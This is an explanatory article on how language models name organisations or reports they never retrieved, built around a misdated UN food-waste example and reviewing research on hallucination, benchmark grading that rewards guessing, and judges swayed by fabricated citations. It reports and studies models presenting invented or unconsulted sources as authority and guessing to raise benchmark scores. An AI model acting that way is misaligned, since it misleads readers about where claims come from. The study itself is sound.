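# Hallucinated authority: when a language model names an organisation or report it never retrieved

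## What does it mean to name a source that was never retrieved?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, often credit a claim to a named organisation or report. Sometimes the model has just searched the web and opened the document it names. Often it has opened nothing, and it generates the name the same way it generates the rest of the sentence. Hallucinated authority means naming an organisation or report as the source of a claim without having retrieved that source, whether or not the claim is true.

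Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how much food households waste. The assistant has no search tool, and nobody has given it a document. It replies, "According to a 2023 report by the UN Environment Programme, households worldwide waste about 631 million tonnes of food a year."

The agency is real and the figure is correct, but the year is wrong. The obvious candidate is the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Food Waste Index Report 2024* (2024), published on 27 March 2024. UNEP's *Food Waste Index Report 2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts household food waste for 2022 at 631 million tonnes, or 60 per cent of the 1.05 billion tonnes wasted by households, shops and food services. The previous edition, UNEP's *Food Waste Index Report 2021* (2021), came out on 4 March 2021 and gave a lower household figure of nearly 570 million tonnes. UNEP published no edition between the two. It did expect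 country data to reach a public UN database by February 2023, but that is a data release, not a report. Some other UNEP document from 2023 may discuss household waste, and a reader can't rule this out because the phrase "a 2023 report" gives no title.

### How the sentence comes about

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "a 2023 report by the UN", the word "Environment" is likely, and after "Environment", "Programme" is even more likely. This process doesn't require a document. A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce this way from the numerical weights set in training, and closed-book answering means answering from that memory alone.

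*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language in its training text, which yields some plausible falsehoods even if every training document is correct. Word-by-word production does not fully explain the problem, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. One of the paper's examples is close to the food-waste answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chat models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none of the models searched the web. Each reply had the form of a proper reference, but together they gave three different titles, with years from 2002 to 2007, and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. None of the titles or years was correct.

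A retrieval step is a search or page fetch whose result goes into the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a model's parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights, with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which they called non-parametric memory. The experiments in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) use a simple version, in which a search program finds Wikipedia text relevant to the question and the experimenters add it to the question before the model answers. The retrieval log is the record of the queries run and the pages returned or opened for one answer.

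The same experiments included a variant called GenRead, in which the model writes a background document and then answers from it. The model's input looks much the same as it does with retrieval, since both include a passage to draw on, but only retrieval involves a source. A log of real fetches distinguishes the two, and the log for the food-waste answer is empty.

A source can appear in several places on the screen. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and classified the ways of presenting that evidence. A narrative citation, in their terms, makes the reference part of the sentence, as in the in-text attribution "According to a 2023 report by the UN Environment Programme". An in-line citation comes directly after the claim and is usually a link in a chat assistant. A citation report is a separate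 list of references beside the answer, like the source panel in a chat interface. The panel commonly uses data stored separately from the answer's prose, so the prose can name UNEP while the panel shows nothing.

In-line citations appear in 62 per cent of the studies in the survey. Schreieder and colleagues counted 126 approaches that bring in external sources and only 25 that rely on what the model holds in its parameters. Naming an agency from memory in running prose belongs to the less studied category, and findings about links and reference lists should be applied to it with some care.

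### Existence, support and provenance

Someone who wants to check an attribution has three things to find out, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The simplest question is whether the source exists, and it has to be answered separately for the agency and the document. UNEP is a real agency, but it never published a 2023 edition of its Food Waste Index.

A source supports a claim if it contains that claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) supplied the standard definition, under the name "attributable to identified sources". An evaluator first rewrites the model's output as a proposition that can stand alone, so "They waste about 631 million tonnes" becomes "Households worldwide wasted about 631 million tonnes of food in 2022." The evaluator then asks whether a person who had read the source would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where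 P is the source and s is the proposition. The test uses "according to", the same phrase that causes the trouble here, and doesn't check whether the model ever retrieved P. The food-waste claim passes the test when P is the 2024 edition and fails when P is the 2021 edition.

Provenance is the remaining check: did this answer come from that source? Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, noticed that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for different things. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that backs the output up. A contributive attribution identifies a training document that strongly influenced the model to produce it. Their framework covers both with a single definition:

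A(Z, D, v, α) = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

Z is the set of stretches of output that need a source, and D is the collection that sources may come from. The evaluator v scores how well a source s serves as an attribution for a stretch z, and the pair counts as an attribution if it scores at least α. These attributions are corroborative if v measures whether s entails z, and contributive if v measures how much s influenced the output.

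Under this definition, whether A contains a source for the food-waste answer depends on the choice of D, even though the answer's wording stays the same. If D is the set of pages in the retrieval log, it is empty because the model retrieved nothing, so A is also empty whatever the evaluator or threshold. If D is everything UNEP has published and the evaluator tests for entailment, A includes the 2024 report.

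The model may have learned the figure from UNEP's own report, in which case "according to UNEP" may be fair. But it could equally have picked the figure up from a newspaper or a charity's web page, and it is hard to establish which. *DataDignity* (2026), a project on tracing outputs back to candidate training documents, warns that a high-ranked document is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim about training or generation. From here on, provenance therefore means retrieval for the answer in question, which anyone with the log can check.

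A source can support a statement even if the model didn't take the statement from it, and this happens even in systems that retrieve documents. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish citation correctness (the cited document backs the statement) from citation faithfulness (the model really relied on the document). They use the term post-rationalisation for unfaithful citations, where the answer follows the model's prior beliefs and the cited document merely agrees with it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found this in roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

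Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model was answering from memory by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant and asking the question again. In the food-waste case, this would mean changing 631 to, say, 480 in the retrieved page; a model that still answers 631 is drawing on memory. They also tried the usual automatic support check, in which a second model judges whether the passage entails the claim, and it did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from retrieved ones. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check finds no mismatch.

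A claim can pass all three checks and still be false. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, once presented as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. The article existed, it contained the claim, and the summary appears to have come from it.

### Four cases

When a model has retrieved nothing, provenance fails by definition, but existence and support can still hold or fail. The sentences in the table, the "Global Kitchen Waste Atlas" and the "World Council on Household Food Loss" are all invented.

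| Case | What the reader sees | Existence | Support | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right report and right figure, recalled from memory | "According to UNEP's Food Waste Index Report 2024, households wasted 631 million tonnes of food in 2022." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real agency, wrong report or year | "According to a 2023 UNEP report, households waste 631 million tonnes of food a year." | Agency yes, that edition no | Only in the 2024 edition | No |
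| Real agency, no such report | "According to UNEP's Global Kitchen Waste Atlas, households waste 631 million tonnes of food a year." | Agency yes, report no | Nothing to check | No |
| Invented agency | "According to the World Council on Household Food Loss, households waste 631 million tonnes of food a year." | No | Nothing to check | No |

The line between a misdated report and a non-existent one is blurry. "A 2023 UNEP report" counts as misdated because a similar real report contains the figure, but a stricter reader could say that no such report exists. The choice matters little because both are false attributions, as is the invented agency. In each case, the named source either does not exist or does not contain the claim attributed to it.

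The accurate recall is harder to classify, because a reader who looks up the report will find the figure in it. A doctor who cites a guideline from memory does nothing wrong, so why treat a language model differently?

The doctor has presumably read the guideline, and a patient can ask when, but someone reading the chat assistant's reply has only the sentence. All four rows of the table offer the same sort of sentence in the same assured tone. A reader who trusts "according to" is right in one row and wrong in the other three, and can't tell which row applies. A correct answer doesn't show where it came from either. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" whether the document it has been given supports the answer or is irrelevant to it.

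Including accurate recalls also makes the pattern easier to identify. If they were excluded, anyone checking an answer for the pattern would have to find and read the named report. Under the current definition, they need only the answer and the log. But the definition groups harmless sentences with harmful ones, so a count of unretrieved attributions (the single instances of the pattern) is not a count of errors.

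### Neighbouring errors, and the word "hallucination"

Naming a source that was never retrieved resembles a better-known fault, the fabricated bibliography entry, which gives an author, title and year for a work that nobody wrote. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists invented research citations and non-existent court cases among fabricated information. A fabricated entry is always false, and its detail usually makes it easy to expose by searching a library catalogue or a court register, whereas an attribution in prose may be true and often gives too little detail to look up.

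Misquoting a retrieved page is nearly the reverse problem. Suppose the assistant opens UNEP's key messages and then writes that households waste 1.05 billion tonnes, mistaking the total for the household share. The source exists and appears in the log. The only problem is that it doesn't support the claim, and a reader who follows the link can find the mistake.

Researchers have never quite agreed on what "hallucination" means. In early work on automatic summaries, the word covered any content that the source text did not support, whether or not it was true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) states that "Hallucinations are not necessarily erroneous", although over 90 per cent of those from the best system in that study were. For *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung had annotators label 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 machine-written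 summaries. Of these, 441 were missing from the source text but true, and 421 were missing and either false or impossible to confirm. Under the older usage, accurate recall counts as a hallucination, but for a poor reason, since a closed-book answer has no source text and everything in it would therefore count.

Later definitions of hallucination mostly exclude a correct claim credited to a correctly named source that the model never retrieved. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and Shao defines them as inaccurate outputs that look plausible. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for separating hallucination from factual error. They count an output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the input, whether or not it is true. By this standard, a correct figure from a correctly named report is not a hallucination if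 both appear in the training data, and neither is a wrong figure that appears in some training document.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the closest-fitting definition of hallucination, from Augenstein and colleagues, which is based on whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. Someone must still specify that evidence, and a closed-book assistant had none. "Hallucination" is therefore a loose term for accurate recall, where the agency, report and figure are all correct. The model still didn't consult the report, though a reader would naturally infer from "according to" that it had.

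## Why does a model write "according to" an agency it has not consulted?

In training, a language model gets a great deal of practice at the form of an attribution but very little at matching a particular report to a particular figure. News stories, press releases and encyclopedia entries are full of phrases like "according to a report by", nearly always naming a document, then the body that published it, then a claim. The statement that UNEP's 2024 report put household food waste at 631 million tonnes appears in far fewer places. Many official statistics appear only in the report that first gave them and perhaps in a news story or two.

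Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, adjusts the weights to make the words that come next in that text more probable. It trains the wording of a citation and its factual content in the same way. After a question about food waste, "According to" is a likely opening, UNEP is a likely name because it publishes on the subject, and a recent year is likely to follow. This explanation is a reconstruction, since no published experiment seems to have traced an attribution through these steps.

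### Facts that appear only once

The difference between a pattern and an isolated fact is central to the statistical account that Kalai and colleagues give. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test, called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier sees a text and has to say which set it belongs to. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can sit this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's errors when writing then have a lower bound that depends on its errors in the test:

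err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its rate of wrong verdicts in the test. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the texts it would call valid with the share of training text among them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities.

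Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones and makes few mistakes. But a person's name does not indicate their birthday, so a model that never saw the date in training cannot tell the right one from the 364 wrong ones.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

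err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The assumptions are strict. Each question has a single correct answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data contains that answer or "I don't know", never a mistake, and there is only one way to word each fact.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0), it must give a wrong birthday at least 18 per cent of the time. By the same theorem, some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20 per cent, so the bound is nearly tight here. It is much weaker for small collections. With a million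 statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed error rate falls below 8 per cent, and with ten thousand the right-hand side is negative, so the bound sets no minimum error rate.

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, indicate how many facts the data missed altogether. Kalai and colleagues take this idea from an estimator by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are one-offs, roughly a fifth of new observations will be things the sample never contained. A model could memorise the singletons, but a calibrated model still answers many questions about the missing facts, because the text it imitates usually gives an answer.

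The paper applies the bound to birthdays, and extending it to attributions is an inference. Nobody seems to have counted how many pairings of a report with a figure occur exactly once in a training corpus. Attributions also break the assumption of randomness, because the agency is fairly predictable from the subject. Only a few international bodies publish on food waste, for example. The edition, year and exact title are much harder to predict. On this account, a model should name a plausible agency more reliably than it names the right document, as it does in the food-waste answer.

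### Famous works and obscure ones

If frequency in the training text matters this much, a model should reproduce well-known documents better than obscure ones. Academic references offer a rough check, because a paper's citation count gives some idea of how often it appears in training text.

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, then checked the 100 references by hand against Google Scholar. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a longer version of the study, reports that 15 references were fully correct, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 were invented.

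References with more than the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 on average, against 0.725 for the rest. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the statistics imply that it included all 100 references, even the invented ones. Invented papers have no citations to count, so they were probably placed in the low group automatically.

The second analysis avoids this problem by using only real papers, 81 of them. Niimi measured how closely each generated reference matched the true one and found a correlation of 0.75 between this similarity and the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. The relationship is strong, but it comes from one model and one discipline, and citation count is only a proxy for a frequency that Niimi could not observe directly.

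The prompt may also have encouraged invention. It required structured data with no explanation, which, as Niimi notes, effectively ruled out "I don't know" as a reply. However, it included an instruction to leave a field blank if unsure.

A model seems to need less repetition to learn some parts of a reference than others. Niimi found that titles and first authors were the first details to come out right as a paper's citations increased, while journal names, volumes and page numbers needed far more citations. The longer version of the study describes publication years as essentially unlearned, but the shorter version lists the year among the details that partly wrong references tended to get right. The result for years is therefore unsettled, and the year is the detail that is wrong in the food-waste sentence.

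*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) collected about 12,000 references from each of several models, all generated from parametric memory, and found that the author field was the least accurate in every model. This and the earlier finding can both be right, since a model may recall the first author correctly and get later ones wrong.

An invented reference often contains real parts. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 produced one titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The paper does not exist, but the journal is real, the words "RFM and CLV" open the title of a genuine paper by other people, and two of the surnames come from the byline of a third work. An attribution that names a real agency and a report it never wrote mixes real and invented parts in the same way.

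Prominence can also make a name more likely to be attached to a work that does not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers. They estimated how many were invented by comparing the share they could not match to any known work with the share before chat assistants existed. When an invented title carried a real researcher's name, that researcher had on average 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references. People wrote the papers, and some may have used search tools, so this is not a clean test of a model's memory. But the result fits the idea that models easily generate familiar names, whether or not they belong there, and UNEP and the World Health Organization are among the most familiar agency names.

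### Why guessing pays

The bound from singletons applies to a model that has only been pretrained. It doesn't explain why the model still guesses after developers train it further, partly to stop it making things up, when it could always answer "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the tests used to compare models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

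Their proposal is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with zero for abstaining. A guess then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint prints 2 for this case, which is a slip.) A model that is 60 per cent sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it does better to abstain. At 80 per cent it should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and ought to answer, and at exactly 75 per cent the two choices are equal. Under ordinary grading there is no penalty, and the 60 per cent guess simply earns 0.6.

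The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds some evidence that this matters in practice. It cites results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, but it still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

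They also ran four more capable models on the same questions (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated in the prompt how much credit an abstention would earn. The models abstained more as that credit rose. But at the levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The grading argument explains why a model guesses a figure when unsure better than it explains why the model adds a source. If a benchmark question is about how much food households waste, answering "631 million" may earn a point, but adding "according to a 2023 UNEP report" doesn't affect the score. The argument applies directly only when the question asks for the source, because the name is then the answer. In other cases, imitating the training text may be enough to produce the phrase, perhaps with help from later training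 on people's preferences.

### Objections to the account

The singleton bound explains where the pressure to make errors comes from, but it tells us less about a finished chat assistant than its wide circulation might suggest. It doesn't predict how often a particular assistant will name the wrong report. The bound holds for calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues point out that later training tends to disturb calibration. They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a very limited language model.

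Another worry is the definition of a fact. The singleton result grew out of an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) observes that this framework has no notion of truth in the usual sense. A statement is a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. This definition suits attributions badly, because if newspapers regularly credited the 631 million figure to the wrong UNEP report, the wrong credit would be a fact.

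The 2025 paper avoids the difficulty by letting E be any set of errors, but it has to assume that the training data contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues accept that real training data contains many, and they expect this to raise error rates. A model can therefore produce a false attribution without guessing, by repeating one that a journalist made.

The grading argument proves only that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score. How well it explains the behaviour of real models depends on how strongly developers select for those scores, a link that Kalai and colleagues argue for but don't measure. They acknowledge that several training methods have reduced hallucination even though the benchmarks stayed the same, so developers evidently respond to other things as well.

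The framework treats every response as correct, wrong or an abstention, which is perhaps its most serious limitation for attributions. Careful writers often choose something in between. In the food-waste answer, "According to the UN Environment Programme" would at least have named the right publisher for the figure, and the reader would have lost very little without "2023". Kalai and colleagues mention omitting details as one way to signal uncertainty, but their analysis does not cover it.

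A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. This is one reason systems that retrieve documents sometimes still answer from memory.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

At least one chat model appears not to answer by default, although the grading argument alone might lead us to expect that it would. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement for parts of the model out of "features", internal units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. They then tested these connections by turning features up or down in the original model.

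One of their examples uses an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format alone activates these features, so the researchers describe refusal as the default. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates other features, which represent known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

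The interventions mostly support this explanation. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The case closest to a false attribution involves Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

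Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. They tentatively suggest that recognising the name held back the refusal, even though the model had no correct paper to give. Once it began to answer, a famous paper on the right subject was a plausible continuation.

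Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. They caution that the circuit they describe is probably one part of a larger mechanism.

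In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found components that indicate whether the model can recall facts about, for example, an athlete or a film. They trained the autoencoders on the base model, before any chat training, yet altering these components changed how often the chat version refused to answer. This suggests that chat training made use of an existing recognition mechanism.

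A small follow-up posted on a forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, repeated the Batkin experiment on a small Google model. Adding Jordan's features to the Batkin prompt at double strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, making it the model's top prediction. The effect is in the expected direction, though the probability is still low.

These experiments all concern athletes, films and researchers, and no one appears to have run them on agencies or their reports, so what follows is an inference. UNEP is a familiar name, like Karpathy's. Recognising it could stop the model from refusing even when it has no reliable memory of which edition contains the figure, and the model would then fill in the rest of the attribution with a plausible guess.

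The comparison is not exact, because the user supplied the name in the Karpathy case, while the model brought in UNEP itself when asked about household waste. The subject may be enough to prevent a refusal, since Lindsey and colleagues suppose that familiar topics work the same way as familiar names. But their experiments cover the decision made at the very start of a reply. It is unknown whether anything comparable happens halfway through a sentence, when the model has written "According to a" and has to produce a year and a publisher.

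The model might select the agency before it starts the sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half the poems they studied, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line that would end with it. If the same happens with sources, features for "UNEP" could be active before "According to" appears, and the phrase would lead up to a name that was already likely. In the word-by-word reconstruction above, by contrast, the model writes the phrase first and then fills in a name.

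Models' behaviour also suggests that they hold some information about which sources are real. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) found that models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent lists of authors when asked repeatedly about a reference they had invented, but often recalled a real reference's authors accurately. This information did not stop the models from inventing references.

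Researchers could test the known-entity explanation by asking a model for an agency's report on a subject the agency has never covered. If the explanation is right, the model should invent a report more readily for UNEP than for an obscure regional waste authority, because the unfamiliar name would leave the default refusal in place.

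## Does later training reward the sound of authority?

Imitating news stories and encyclopedia entries may be enough to explain why a pretrained model writes "according to", but later training could strengthen the habit. After pretraining, developers usually adjust a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give the chosen answers higher scores, and train the chat model to write answers that score well. A language model, called a model judge, can also do the comparing in place of people.

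A chat model could learn a preference for named sources from the comparisons used in its training. This can happen only if people or judges favour answers that name sources, the reward reflects that preference, and training on the reward makes the model habitually name sources it never consulted.

### What people choose

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chat models with web search, compared the answers side by side and voted for the one they preferred. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Three experts also judged a sample of 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the visitor 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for random voting.

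The researchers analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chat model a strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Developers commonly fit reward models with the same formula, using the score of an answer instead of the strength of a model. To study a feature such as the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues added a term βz to the difference between the two models' strengths, where z is the normalised difference in that feature between their answers.

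The number of citations had a coefficient (β) of 0.209. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit increase in citations on the normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, so the same increase in length raises the chance to about 58 per cent.

The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claim-citation pairs, read each cited page and labelled it as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation was associated with almost as many extra votes as a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

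Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may be responding to that. The two coefficients are suggestively close, but any mistakes in the automatic labelling would also make supporting and irrelevant citations look more alike than they are.

Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to get slightly fewer votes (β = −0.071), while those that cited technical sites, community platforms or social media tended to get slightly more, so voters did not simply favour the most established sources. One possible reason for the Wikipedia result is that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a query about current events.

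The citation counts cover links to web pages, whereas a phrase like "according to UNEP" has no link for a voter to click. In the closest comparison to a closed-book answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro was entered in the arena without its search tool. Against models with search, it won 90 contests, lost 126 and tied 99, a significant difference. In a general-purpose arena, it was compared with a version of itself that had search, with inline citations turned off so that they would not influence the vote. The version without search won 156 contests, lost 143 and tied 245, and the difference was not significant.

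Search therefore helped overall only where visitors expected it and could see the citations. But the opponents also differed between the two arenas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the citations. Visitors can choose an answer without believing it, and trust experiments measure belief more directly.

### What reward models and model judges choose

Researchers have tested model judges by adding a source to an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that fabricated citations could disrupt a judge's verdicts. In their own test, Ye and colleagues had a language model invent a plausible book reference and attach it to the worse of two answers. One example is the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, attributed to page 143 of an invented book on decimal comparison. An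 unbiased judge would give the same verdict with or without the reference.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to reward models. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had a language model rewrite them, weakening or removing any appeal to authority in the better answer and adding one to the worse. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving 380 pairs for the authority test. The researchers measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

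The table compares authority with two other superficial features, length and attractive formatting. The first four judges are general-purpose models prompted to compare answers, and the last two are reward models.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed by authority (%) | By length (%) | By formatting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
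| o4-mini | 5.6 | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 12.4 | 21.4 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 22.2 |

Across the seven reward models in the study, authority reversed between 3.5 and 12.4 per cent of correct verdicts. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than the preference for long or well-formatted answers.

The lowest figures may be partly noise, because some verdicts would change after any rewriting. Across all the biases that Zhou and colleagues tested on one Skywork reward model, 288 correct verdicts became wrong and 243 wrong verdicts became correct, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On the other hand, an authority phrase has to outweigh a difference in quality to change a verdict in this test. A much weaker preference could decide between two equally good answers.

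A label outside the answer can have a similar effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested model judges on answers labelled with a supposed author, and the "Expert" label biased GPT-4o the most.

The results from rewritten answers apply fairly directly to hallucinated authority, because the invented source appears inside the answer being judged, just as it does when a chat assistant writes "according to a 2023 UNEP report". One of the examples in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark also opens with "According to". The main difference is that their example names an invented reference work, while a chat assistant often names a real agency.

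Even an unbiased judge that scores only the text cannot reward a model for consulting a source. Zhou and colleagues describe a judge as a function J(I, R, C) of the instruction I, the candidate answers R and the context C of the comparison. If C does not include the retrieval log, two answers with identical wording must get the same score, even if one model opened UNEP's report and the other opened nothing.

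### How authority phrases affect the model that reads them

An authority phrase could also do harm even if training does not reward it, because a model's own words influence what it writes next. If such phrases make a model more likely to accept a doubtful claim, an invented attribution could lead it to make a false statement. Researchers have tested how models react to these phrases, but they put the phrases in the prompt rather than using ones the model had written itself.

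Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected about 82,000 false statements for *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* and added templates such as "According to {source}". GPT-4o-mini hallucinated 24 per cent of the time with the bare statements, 64 per cent when the source was random and 61 per cent when it suited the subject. Two smaller models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, also did worse with a source added, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

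The labels behind these figures are not very reliable. GPT-4.1, another language model, assigned them without web access, and it was right only 75 per cent of the time on an existing hallucination benchmark. In one example, it marked a response as hallucinated because the citation was implausible. Labelling errors may therefore account for some of the increase for random sources, though they explain less of the increase for sources that suited the subject.

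*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tests seven models on true claims as well as false ones. Its benchmark has 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine, which present the claims with real citations, fabricated citations or, as a baseline, no citation. A language model labelled the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 1,500 against human judgements.

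Every model rejected true claims more often when they came with a fabricated citation, with error rates rising by between 3.2 and 22.3 percentage points. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, increased them slightly in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made almost no difference in DeepSeek V3.2.

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. For Llama, Claude and GPT, a general increase in suspicion seems at least as good an explanation, because these models rejected more true claims and accepted fewer false ones when a fabricated citation was present. They may have treated the citation as unreliable and rejected the claim along with it. If so, the citation strongly affected their answers without making them defer to authority.

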